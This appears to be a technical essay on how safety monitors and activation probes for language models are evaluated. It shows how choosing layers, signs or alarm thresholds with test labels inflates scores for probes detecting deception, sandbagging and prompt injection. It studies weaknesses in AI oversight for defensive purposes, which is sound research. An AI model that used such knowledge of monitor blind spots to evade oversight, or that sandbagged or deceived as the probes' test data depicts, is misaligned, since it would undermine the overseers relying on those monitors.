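A paper that picks the layer separately for each task reports 0.95, although either layer used throughout averages 0.825. The difference of 0.125 is not due to chance, but a deployer gets all of it only if they know for certain which task is coming. If they guess the task correctly with probability q, their expected score is 0.70 + 0.25q, which is 0.825 for a coin toss and 0.925 for a guess that is right nine times in ten.

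### How domain generalisation research met the problem

Researchers in domain generalisation train a classifier on several kinds of data, called domains, and test it on a kind it has not seen. They might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches. Many of their papers proposed special training algorithms for this purpose, but the papers chose hyperparameters in different ways, and some did not say how. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed to find out how much the algorithms really helped. They compared three ways of choosing a configuration:

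- **Training-domain validation.** Set aside part of each training domain, pool these parts and pick the configuration that does best on the pool. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out.** Train with each training domain left out in turn, score the model on the missing domain, and pick the configuration with the best average. This assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains in roughly the way they differ from one another.
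- **Test-domain validation, or oracle.** Pick the configuration that does best on labelled examples from the test domain.

The researchers ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets with 20 random configurations each and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. One of the nine algorithms was ordinary training on the pooled data, with nothing added to handle new domains.

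| Selection method | Ordinary training | Best of the eight special algorithms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 0.9 |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 0.5 |

When every algorithm used the same selection method, none beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. With training-domain validation, their version of ordinary training also outperformed the earlier published results they compared it with. They credit this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning.

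Oracle selection added about two points, and hardly any of this can be luck, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose configurations on 20% of the test domain and measured accuracy on the other 80%, much like the builder who divides the target dataset in half. The gain varied widely between datasets. Ordinary training gained 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on Terra Incognita (photographs from wildlife cameras at different locations), but at most 1.4 on any of the other five. On one of those, Office-Home, the oracle choice did 0.4 points worse, which is within the margin of error.

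Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two colours. In two of its domains the colour predicts the label well, and in the third the relationship is reversed. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the special algorithms, tries to ignore features whose relationship to the label changes between domains. It scored 51.8% with training-domain validation, against 52.0% for ordinary training. With oracle selection it scored 70.2%, against 58.5%. The algorithm's advantage of nearly 12 points therefore appeared only with oracle selection. The stable rankings that Fregonara and colleagues found within a single pool of data cannot be assumed to hold when the target differs from the source.

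Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that they do not consider oracle selection "a valid benchmarking methodology", because it requires access to the test domain. The task was to predict well in a domain without seeing data from it, and someone who had labels from that domain could train on them. They still report oracle results, clearly marked, to study algorithms that don't yet have a good selection method. To keep these results meaningful, they allowed only 20 queries per algorithm, one for each configuration, and did not let the oracle choose when to stop training.

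Because of these limits, they say that an oracle score overestimates what someone without target labels could achieve, but may underestimate what someone with those labels could achieve by trying more than 20 configurations.

They also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its hyperparameters. By the same reasoning, a probe design is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose the layer on a new model without labels from the setting where the probe will be used.

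### When the source data points the wrong way

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), which extends DomainBed to time series such as brain recordings and videos, reports a much larger gap. Three of its ten datasets are synthetic and follow the pattern of Colored MNIST. In these three, a dependable feature matches the label 75% of the time in both the training and test domains. A misleading feature matches it 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain.

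All nine algorithms averaged about 10% accuracy on these datasets under training-domain validation, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Validation favoured configurations that relied on the misleading feature because they performed better on the validation data. When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues selected configurations on the test domain instead, the two best algorithms averaged 54.1% and 54.7%, a difference of about 44 points that luck could not plausibly explain.

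On five real datasets in the same collection, a restricted form of oracle selection raised the score of ordinary training only from 66.4% to 68.3%, a gain similar to the one in DomainBed. The synthetic datasets were designed to be extreme, so they show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. A deception probe could have the same problem if, for example, lies were usually longer than honest answers in its training data but usually shorter in deployment. Validation on the source data would then favor the layer that best encodes length.

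### Testing one configuration on several targets

DomainBed allows a different configuration for each test domain. To limit the influence of target labels, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing every trained model on several domains at once, since it is harder to find one configuration that suits them all. In the two-layer example, this rule would lower the reported score from 0.95 to 0.825.

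Yu and colleagues compared choosing a configuration separately for each test domain with choosing one for all of them. They used two image collections with six domains each, training on three domains and testing on the other three. They defined leakage as the difference in accuracy between choosing on the test domains and choosing on validation data from the training domains. Requiring one configuration for all three test domains reduced leakage from 1.26 to 0.72 points in one test group, from 0.82 to 0.53 in another, and from 0.49 to 0.10 in a third. In the fourth, leakage was only 0.07 points even with separate choices. Because they took the highest accuracy on the test data itself, their leakage includes luck as well as knowledge of the test domains, and averaging over more domains reduces both. Some advantage remains in every group because the chosen configuration is still the best one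 for those particular domains.

They also point out that a formal selection procedure cannot keep out all target knowledge. Researchers choose the range of hyperparameters to search, and they may have narrowed it after seeing what worked on the test domains. Every candidate in the search, including the one that source validation picks, then benefits from the target labels.

Some recent papers still use oracle selection. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) adopts test-domain validation and likens it to consulting an oracle. *PEER pressure* (2025) tunes its hyperparameters on the test dataset, but it also compares the methods using models selected on source-domain validation data, so readers can check whether the new method still performs best.

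### Detectors tuned on the outliers they had to find

Out-of-distribution detection is closer to safety monitoring. The detector flags inputs to a classifier that are unlike anything in the training data. Developers can't collect examples of everything unfamiliar, but for years they tuned detectors on a particular set of outliers and tested them on more outliers from the same set.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured this effect in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* by adding a third dataset. They fitted each detector to separate normal images from one set of outliers, then tested it on normal images and a different set of outliers, using 308 combinations of datasets. The simplest detector was an ordinary classifier trained to tell the two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy was almost perfect on validation images from the two datasets it had trained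 on, but 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Validating on held-out images from the familiar outlier set therefore ruled out a lucky fit to particular images, but left nearly all of the inflation in measured accuracy.

The old method overestimated the performance of detectors with more adjustable parts the most. The same may happen to monitors with many settings, because a search over layers, pooling rules and prompts can fit one dataset much more closely than tuning a single threshold can.

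The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the familiar classes at each layer of a network, then takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores. Its inventors fitted the weights separately for every outlier dataset in their tests, using a small labelled sample from that dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) instead weighted all layers equally and set the one remaining parameter using only normal images. With small photographs as the normal data and house numbers as the outliers, AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.899, and the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 82.5% to 43.3%.

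The comparison is imperfect, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from the earlier paper and ran the untuned versions themselves. The loss was also far from universal. With a different set of normal photographs and the same house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector scored almost the same tuned (0.981) and untuned (0.980). Another detector, ODIN, did better untuned on two of the six pairs of datasets. A tuned score can therefore be badly misleading or nearly right, and readers can't tell which from that score alone. The problem is still current. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that builders often tune on whatever outlier set is available, and that performance can vary significantly with the set they pick.

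### When target labels are legitimate

Using target labels is often sensible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would begin by collecting a small labelled set of them. A score obtained with target labels is a fair estimate of performance in deployment if the deployer will have such labels too.

The clearest case is a deployer who will have labels from the target data. A company that installs a misuse monitor for a new customer might ask reviewers to label 200 of the customer's conversations, use those labels to choose the layer, and then keep it fixed. An evaluator can copy this procedure by drawing 200 labelled target examples, choosing the layer on them, scoring the result on other target examples, and repeating with new draws. The evaluator should use the same number of labels as the deployer, since 2,000 would usually lead to a better choice than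 200, and should collect them in the same way. If the deployer's reviewers only label conversations that an existing monitor has flagged, their sample will contain none of the attacks that the monitor missed.

A deployer may also know the type of threat in advance. In the two-layer example, someone who is sure of facing task 1 can use layer A and expect 0.95, but they must learn that layer A suits task 1 from examples outside the test set. If task 1 is role-played deception, for instance, they could choose the layer on one role-play dataset and test it on another made by different people. If the traffic mixes both tasks, the deployer also needs a way to send each conversation to the right layer, and the evaluator should include sorting errors when measuring the monitor's performance.

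Neither condition is easy to meet for strategic deception. Smith and colleagues found that researchers lack reliable examples of it. Using labels from last month's attacks also doesn't guarantee much about a monitor's performance against attackers who have since changed their methods.

A builder who lacks target labels can choose a model using other data that resembles the target more closely than the training data does. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, did this with hospital records. They considered it unrealistic to assume that the test hospital's data would be available for choosing a model, so they reserved a separate group of hospitals for validation. In one experiment they added a misleading feature to the records. In the most severe version, it contradicted the true outcome in at most 20% of cases at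 any training site, in 50% at the validation site and in 90% at the test site. The feature did not help predict the outcome at the validation site, so a model that relied on it would do poorly there, and the builder could reject it without any labels from the test site.

The same monitor can have several honest scores, as long as the report states which labels helped to choose the configuration.

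| Configuration chosen on | Score measured on | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Target data | A monitor moved to a new setting without labels |
| Some target examples | Other target examples | A monitor adapted with that many target labels |
| The target test examples | The same examples | An adapted monitor, plus luck |

A paper that uses the second procedure should describe its monitor as adapted and report how many labels it used, where they came from and which settings it chose with them. It should also give the same labels to any monitor it uses for comparison.

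### What a competent deployer could achieve

Source-only selection may be too pessimistic. Deployers know something about their own traffic, and a test that forbids them to use it may reject a good monitor because of a badly chosen layer. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares two ways of choosing among versions of a model saved during training: by accuracy on the source domains or by accuracy on the target. For models that combined three generalisation techniques, source selection recovered only about 53% of the available gain in one test setting and 26% in another. One model was 1.03 points worse than ordinary training under source selection but 2.80 points better under target selection. However, target selection picked the version with the highest accuracy on the target data itself, so some of the gain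 that source selection missed was luck that no deployer could have had.

Other results are more favorable to source selection. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) trained 64 configurations for each of eight image tasks and measured all of them on the target. The configuration chosen by pooled source validation was on average 0.94 points below the best of the 64, while the median configuration was between 2.8 and 9.5 points below it. Choosing by source validation therefore achieved most of the possible improvement over the median. The true shortfall is probably smaller than 0.94 points, since the best measured score of 64 is partly due to luck.

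Choosing without target labels thus lowers the score by anywhere from less than a point to the 44 points seen on the synthetic time series, depending on how well the source data ranks the candidates for the target. A deployer without target labels cannot tell where in this range their case falls. If they will have some labels, the objection is sound, and the remedy is to test the monitor with a realistic number of them and report that score beside the source-only one. An oracle score is a poor substitute because it assumes the best possible use of labels that the deployer may never have. If they will have none, the source-only score is the relevant one, even if it is disappointing. Collecting more varied source data can still improve it, so a source-only score means little unless the paper also describes the source data.

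More elaborate rules for using the same source data have so far helped less. Zaveri used target results from two datasets to design a rule for choosing configurations. The rule first kept the 16 with the best pooled source validation, then favoured those that did consistently well when each source domain was left out. Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to 14 target domains from two new datasets. It gained 0.10 points on average (95% interval −0.69 to +0.96) and did worse than plain source validation on nine of the 14 domains.

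Freezing the rule mattered because target labels can influence a result even when every choice uses source data alone. A researcher who tries ten source-only rules and publishes the one with the best target scores has used oracle selection to choose the rule. In a later analysis, Zaveri compared nine alternatives with plain source validation across all four datasets. With hindsight, the frozen rule was ahead by 0.09 points on average. But when Zaveri chose a rule using three of the datasets and applied it to the fourth, the chosen rules lost 0.43 points on average, and 1.86 on the worst dataset.

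## Choosing the layer, the pooling rule and the sign of the score

Builders usually choose a probe's layer by sweeping over all of them. With 1,000 labelled source conversations and a 32-layer model, a sweep that uses only source data takes six steps:

1. Run the model over every conversation and save the activations at all 32 layers.
2. Set aside 200 conversations for validation, keeping related ones (such as the honest and deceptive answers to one question) on the same side of the split.
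3. Train one probe per layer on the other 800.
4. Score the 32 probes on the validation conversations.
5. Keep the layer with the highest score, settling ties by a rule fixed beforehand.
6. Score the probe at that layer on the target data.

Target labels can enter at step 4 if the builder scores all 32 probes on the target data and keeps the best. The choice of layer then depends on those labels, and step 6 only repeats a score the builder has already seen. The builder can still truthfully write that the probe never trained on target examples, because its weights come from source data alone. The same selection happens less formally when someone plots the target AUROC of every layer and then writes up the probe at the peak.

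### How much the choice of layer hid in a medical study

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, report results under both procedures for linear probes that flag medically wrong answers. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. The researchers trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, at every second layer of four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the probes on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

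For the main results, they scored every layer on each style's test questions and reported the best, so the chosen layer could differ between styles for the same model. An appendix gives two alternatives. The loss in the table is the AUROC on textbook questions minus the average AUROC on the other three styles.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Labels it needs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each model and style | All four styles | 0.095 |
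| One layer per model, best on average over the styles | All four styles | 0.080 |
| One layer per model, best on textbook questions | Textbook only | 0.160 |

A deployer who has labels only for textbook questions should expect the loss in the last row. The main results understate that loss of 0.160 by 0.065, or about two fifths. Since the first rule also picks the best possible layer for textbook questions, the two rules' scores on the other styles must differ by at least 0.065.

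The middle row shows a smaller loss even though one shared layer cannot score higher than the best layer for each style. The loss is a difference between two scores, and using the shared layer lowers the score on textbook questions more than on the others, so the difference is smaller.

Some of the 0.065 gap is probably luck. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.037, and each sweep covered 13 to 17 layers. If the layers were equally good, picking the highest-scoring one would still raise the measured AUROC by about 0.02 with 90% of their error variance shared, and by about 0.045 with half shared. Even if luck added 0.045, the rest of the gap would come from knowing which layer suits which style.

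Mishra and colleagues defend their main rule by arguing that the choice of layer is stable, since in a typical case eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best layer's. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the intervals extend about 0.06 to either side, so two layers could differ by 0.1 and still overlap. Mishra and colleagues themselves caution that overlap does not show two conditions to be equal. If the layers had been interchangeable, choosing among them on textbook questions would have barely reduced measured performance.

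The rule also affects their central comparison. Moving the probe from MedQA to MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, reduced performance by 0.21, which they describe as roughly twice the loss from a change in style. However, they measured the MedMCQA loss without target labels, using the layer that had done best on MedQA textbook questions, while target labels had reduced the loss from the change in style. With the textbook layer used for both, the losses are 0.21 and 0.16, a ratio of 1.3. Their conclusion that a new exam hurts performance more than a new style still holds, as they note, but by a much smaller margin.

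Choosing the layer without target labels also lowers AUROC more on some targets than on others. On a third set of medical questions, from the MMLU benchmark, using the target labels to choose the layer raised the average AUROC only from about 0.65 to 0.67.

### When every layer scores close to 1

Source data can also be a poor basis for choosing a layer, because scores may barely differ between layers. Bajwa and Poesio found that their deception probes had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12 because their rule was to use the earliest layer with the highest score. Such small differences could hardly predict which layer would do best on Roleplaying, where all five probes did far worse.

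A layer that represents deception and a layer that represents something easier can both reach the maximum validation score of 1 on the source data. For example, if the deceptive training examples all contain the word "deceptive" in their instructions, a probe can separate the classes by detecting traces of that word. Distinguishing the two layers requires data in which the word and deception do not always occur together. When many layers tie, the tie-breaking rule determines which one is selected.

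This can turn out badly, as it did for the two older probes for which von Klinski and colleagues departed from their usual method. Their rule also took the earliest layer with the highest validation score, which led to layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on identical factual statements placed after an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other was trained on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered with yes and no. In both cases the two classes differ in a few obvious words, which probably explains why a layer near the input was enough to separate them.

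Von Klinski and colleagues report scores on two versions of their persona test, both for these layers and for the ones they chose using role-play data instead. In the first version, the false answers come from the persona and the true ones from the ordinary assistant, so a probe can succeed just by detecting the persona. In the second, the true and false answers follow the same persona prompt.

| Probe | Layer | Chosen on | Different prompts | Same prompt |
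|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 4 | Source data | 0.645 | 0.472 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 22 | Role-play data | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Single question | 5 | Source data | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| Single question | 36 | Role-play data | 0.196 | 0.655 |

The role-play data greatly helped the first probe on the version where noticing a persona is enough, and slightly hurt it on the other version. The effects were reversed for the second probe. Adding a dataset can therefore prevent the choice of a useless layer without leading to one that works in general.

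The exception does little to weaken the study's conclusions, because it favours the older probes over the new one von Klinski and colleagues propose. They chose the new probe's layer on source data, and it still scored highest on both versions, at 0.980 and 0.976. If they had made the exception only for their own probe, readers would have had good reason to discount its lead.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used probes to detect instructions an attacker has hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Validation scores were near 1.0 at most layers, so they treated all layers within 0.005 of the best score as tied and chose the one closest to the middle of the model. They set this rule before looking at any test data.

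They then checked how much performance the rule had lost in applications that the probes had not been trained on. The chosen layer was the best for three of the six models, 0.04 below the best for two, and 0.08 below it for Qwen3.5-9B, whose best layers were early ones. The average loss was about 0.03, some of which is probably due to luck.

Kale and Vishwanath also show why the validation scores were so high. A classifier that used only seven facts about the conversation, such as the step number and the length of the latest text, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model's activations, because attacks in the standard data come at predictable moments and make the text longer. When they compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the attack, the typical AUROC of a standard probe fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in familiar applications. Builders can make such matched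 pairs from source data, and validating on them would give the layers' scores more room to differ.

An unrestricted search may even choose a layer at the model's input. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, trained probes to recognise harmful purposes in instructions to robots. Instructions for the same task, such as turning on a stove, differ only in the stated reason, for example getting ready for dinner or burning a cat's paws. For both robot models, the search chose layers at or near the input. For OpenVLA-OFT, it chose layer 0 in four of the five rounds, each of which held out a different task. Layer 0 contains the token embeddings, which represent each token before the model has related it to the others. The AUROC there was between 0.96 and 1.00, about the same as for a classifier that uses only which words occur.

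Karne and Balaji responded by excluding the first quarter of the layers in every model, and set this limit before seeing any results obtained under it. The exclusion did not inflate the probes' scores. On instructions that state the harm as a plain fact, the probes on the two robot models scored 0.80 and 0.83 at the newly chosen layers.

Restricting the search did affect what they could conclude, though. They report that training a model to control a robot makes harmful intent harder to read from its activations, but they acknowledge that the information may have moved to layers outside the search. For the second robot model, π0.5, the search chose layer 4, the lowest layer allowed, in two of the five rounds. In those rounds, the limit may have determined the layer as much as the scores did.

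### Which tokens to read

Knowing where a behaviour shows up in the text can partly replace labels when choosing a pooling rule. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token and averaging probes with one that learns how much weight to give each token (attention pooling). One set of probes detects high-stakes conversations, where the evidence may be anywhere in the text. On unfamiliar conversations, an averaging probe did best, at 0.774, while the better of the two last-token probes scored 0.687.

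Another set of probes detects sycophancy, meaning replies that agree with a user's false claim. The training replies follow a template and differ mainly in their final words. On unfamiliar arithmetic questions, a last-token probe scored highest, at 0.879, and the averaging probes scored lowest. A builder could have predicted both results by reading a few training examples.

Held-out source examples were a decent guide for sycophancy and high stakes. For sycophancy, the same last-token probe came first on both source and target data. For high stakes, attention pooling scored higher on the source data, 0.996 to 0.993, but choosing it would have lowered the score on the unfamiliar conversations by 0.019. Deception was harder to judge because three of the five probes tied at 1.000 on the source data. The probe with the lowest source score, 0.948, came second when Bajwa and Poesio combined the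 two unfamiliar deception datasets.

Scores on source data can also favor the worse reading position. Mishra and colleagues tried reading the activations at the last token of the question and at the first token of the answer, choosing the layer on textbook questions in both cases. On textbook questions, the average AUROC was 0.776 at the last question token and 0.780 at the first answer token. Across the other three styles, the averages were 0.703 and 0.609. (These averages probably include rewrites of questions from the training set, which would raise both.) Selecting by textbook score would have favored the first answer token by 0.004, although it scored 0.094 lower on average in the other styles.

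### The sign of the score

A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 usually ranks harmful cases below harmless ones. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the order and turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so 0.2 becomes 0.8. The sign is therefore a hyperparameter with two values, although few people would think to list it as one. Training normally sets the sign, because the source labels determine which direction counts as deceptive. A builder who reverses it after seeing the target results has used target labels to choose it.

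In an August 2026 replication on five small models, deception probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging data, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. With the sign reversed, the same probes would score between 0.727 and 0.843, which would look respectable, but only labels from the sandbagging data could justify the reversal. A deployer without those labels would have installed a monitor that usually scored honest effort as more deceptive than sandbagging.

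Picking whichever sign scores better on the test data inflates the score slightly. A worthless probe tested on 50 harmful and 50 harmless cases will score above or below 0.5 by chance, and reporting the better sign raises its expected AUROC to about 0.55. Chance variation of that size cannot explain a score of 0.157. A probe with that score does carry information about the target data, but a deployer can use that information only after learning which sign is correct.

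The right sign can also change from one dataset to the next. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a single-question probe whose designers had already reversed its direction based on empirical results. Besides the two persona tests, von Klinski and colleagues scored the probe on three tests in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it. The second column of scores below is one minus the first.

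| Test | Sign as published | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and assistant answers under different prompts | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Both answers under the persona prompt | 0.655 | 0.345 |
| The true answer is the less probable one | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| The true answer contradicts what the persona believes | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| The true answer breaks a formatting instruction | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Average | 0.490 | 0.510 |

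Neither sign is better than guessing on average, but a builder who picked the better sign for each test separately would report an average of 0.81.

Von Klinski and colleagues attribute failures like these to what the probes learned. In the last test, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two candidate answers are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. All the other earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393 on this test. In their training data, the honest answers had apparently also followed instructions. A probe that tracks instruction-following will score well when the true answers follow the instructions and below 0.5 when only the false ones do, so a sign that suits one dataset may be wrong for the next.

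If a deployer can label some target examples, the sign is one of the settings that takes the fewest labels to get right. For a probe with a true AUROC of 0.20, ten harmful and ten harmless examples give a standard error of about 0.10, so the measured AUROC would very rarely exceed 0.5. An evaluator who uses these labels to set the sign should report the probe as adapted with twenty labels.

### Choosing without target labels

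The simplest rule is to fix the relative depth in advance, for example by always reading the layer halfway through the model. This involves no search, so it cannot inflate the score unless the builder picked the depth after seeing target results. But the best depth varies. On source data, the best layer has been as early as 18 of 80 for one of von Klinski and colleagues' probes, trained on true and false statements, and as late as 29 of 32 for the medical probe on Llama-3-8B. Even within one model, Bajwa and Poesio's method selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. The middle layer is unlikely to be the best, but Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest that the loss in performance is often small.

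Cross-validation on the source data picks a layer suited to the behaviour and works well as long as the scores are not saturated. Leave-one-domain-out folds suit a target that differs from the source. Karne and Balaji held out a whole task at a time, and a builder with several datasets can hold out each in turn. If several layers score almost the same, the builder can fall back on the fixed depth, as Kale and Vishwanath did. Their margin of 0.005 may be too narrow for small validation sets. With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.95 is about 0.016, so layers that differ by 0.01 may well be equally good.

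Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, followed a clean version of this procedure. For each model and type of probe, they chose one layer on validation questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA and kept it for two other datasets. A small neural network was the best type of probe in validation, and it was also the best in five of the six combinations of model and new dataset.

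In the sixth, the validation scores were misleading. For Qwen2.5-3B, the neural network scored 0.792 in validation but only 0.573 on PopQA, a dataset about obscure entities. The simplest linear probe scored 0.541 in validation and 0.672 on PopQA. Bhandari and colleagues note that models often respond to PopQA questions by asking for clarification, which their automatic labelling counts as a wrong answer, so the labels may partly explain the reversal. Even so, an evaluator who follows a source-only rule has to report 0.573.

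A third option is to average several layers instead of choosing one. The builder fixes a range in advance, such as the middle third of the model, trains a probe at each layer in it, rescales the scores on source data so that no layer dominates, and averages them. Averaging layers barely improved Lee and colleagues' hallucination probes, so there is little reason to expect a much better monitor. Its main use is to protect against picking one bad layer from a group that looked identical in validation. It fails if most of the probes have learned the same wrong cue.

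Builders can also make the source data more varied before they choose. The 4,000 rewrites in the medical study cost about $20 and needed no new medical labels, because each one keeps the label of the original answer. A builder with similar rewrites could choose the layer with the best average over all four styles without any labels from real patients or clinicians. That rule gave a loss of 0.080.

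The true loss would be somewhat larger, because Mishra and colleagues chose that layer on the same questions they used to measure it. Machine-written styles are also an imperfect substitute for questions written by people. The probe for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.542 on 84 questions that people had posted on Reddit, compared with 0.739 on the rewrites in a patient's voice. For deception probes, more varied training prompts may help more than a better layer, since Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of those prompts matters more than the layer.

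## Choosing the alarm threshold

A monitor's layer, pooling rule and sign determine how it ranks conversations, and its threshold determines which ones set off an alarm. Builders usually set the threshold in one of three ways.

Many monitors use a default threshold, typically 0.5. This makes sense if the score is an accurate probability of harm and a missed attack is as bad as a false alarm, but usually neither is true. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples produces probabilities that fit that mixture, not traffic in which one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

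Others run the monitor on harmless conversations that were not used in training (calibration data) and set the threshold at a quantile of the scores, such as the score that only 5% of the conversations exceed. Alfano and colleagues chose the threshold for their cyber misuse probe this way.

The remaining option is to try every threshold on the labelled test data and keep the best, often as measured by F1. F1 combines the detection rate R with the precision P, which is the share of alarms that are correct:

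F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the example with ten scored conversations, a threshold of 0.5 produces four correct alarms and two false ones, for an F1 of 0.73. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes one false alarm and lifts F1 to 0.80. Only someone who had seen the labels would know to make this change, so it is oracle selection applied to the threshold.

### The oracle threshold in a standard metric

Papers often report a "detection rate at 1% false positives". To calculate it, the evaluator finds the threshold that 1% of the harmless test cases exceed, then calculates the share of harmful test cases above it. This tunes the threshold on the test scores and the labels that show which cases are harmless, but a deployer has to fix the threshold before seeing either. The tuning is easy to miss because software usually does it while drawing the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false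 positive rate for every possible threshold.

Chance makes such a figure too favourable when there are few harmless test cases. With 100 of them, a 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm, and the curve gives the highest detection rate possible at that limit. This puts the threshold just above the second-highest harmless score. On average, 2/101 of new harmless conversations from the same distribution will exceed that score, so the true false positive rate is about 2%, twice the stated rate. With 10,000 harmless cases, the average is 1.01%, and the difference is negligible.

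Collecting more cases does not remove a difference between source and target data. Suppose harmless and harmful conversations in the source data each have normally distributed scores, with means of 0 and 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of harmless conversations and 80% of harmful ones. Suppose also that every score is 0.8 higher in the target data, perhaps because the conversations are longer.

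| Data | Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.645, set on source data | 5% | 80% |
| Target | 1.645, kept from the source | 20% | 95% |
| Target | 2.445, read off the target curve | 5% | 80% |

An evaluator who reads the target curve will report 80% detection at 5% false positives and an AUROC of 0.96, the same as on the source data. But a company that installed the monitor with its original threshold would get 20,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless conversations instead of the 5,000 it had planned for. If only the harmless scores had risen, the company would still get 20,000 false alarms and 80% detection at that threshold, while the target curve would show 52% detection at 5% false positives.

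Figures read off a curve are still useful for comparing how well two monitors rank cases. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared a probe for prompt attacks with Llama Guard 3, which flagged 3.0% of the harmless test prompts. Fomin set the probe's threshold to flag the same share. The probe then caught 60.4% of the attacks hidden in outside material such as emails, while Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%. This is good evidence that the probe ranks these attacks better, but a deployer could not count on the probe's 3.0% false alarm rate, because Fomin set the threshold on the same harmless prompts used to measure that rate.

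Rates read off a curve can also be wrong. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, rechecked 21 published versions of a guardrail for AI agents. The original code had estimated the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting cases. At least one of the two rates was wrong for every version. For one version, the published false positive rate was 50.0%, but a direct count gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

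### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Even when calibration and target data come from the same distribution, a threshold based on a few cases may be too low. Suppose a builder has m independent harmless cases, sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, and raises an alarm only above it. Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate. The threshold is too low only if none of the m cases came from the top-scoring share α of harmless traffic, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability at or below δ, the builder needs

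m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the builder needs 59 cases. Stricter limits require many more.

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this requirement to probes on four datasets. One dataset, of web-browsing tasks, had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few even for a 10% limit. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on this dataset, but Gao set no threshold and reported no detection rate. Without a threshold, the probe could not raise false alarms, but Gao did not count this as a success.

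Having only the minimum of 59 cases lowers the detection rate. The builder must then use the highest score as the threshold, and the true false positive rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, well below the permitted 5%. In the example with normal distributions, the detection rate would typically be about 59% instead of 80%. With 93 cases the builder could use the second-highest score, and with the 372 cases in Gao's largest calibration set, the twelfth-highest.

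The formula assumes independent cases, so conversations from the same user count for less here too.

### Several chances to raise an alarm

A monitor for an AI agent may score dozens of steps in one task, and a single alarm is enough to stop the task or send it to a reviewer. If each of n steps in a harmless task has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

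1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. With ten steps per task and a 5% false positive rate per step, the false positive rate per task is 5% if the steps in a task always cross the threshold together, and 50% if no task ever has more than one false alarm. The rate per step is the same in both cases, so more step-level data cannot show which one applies.

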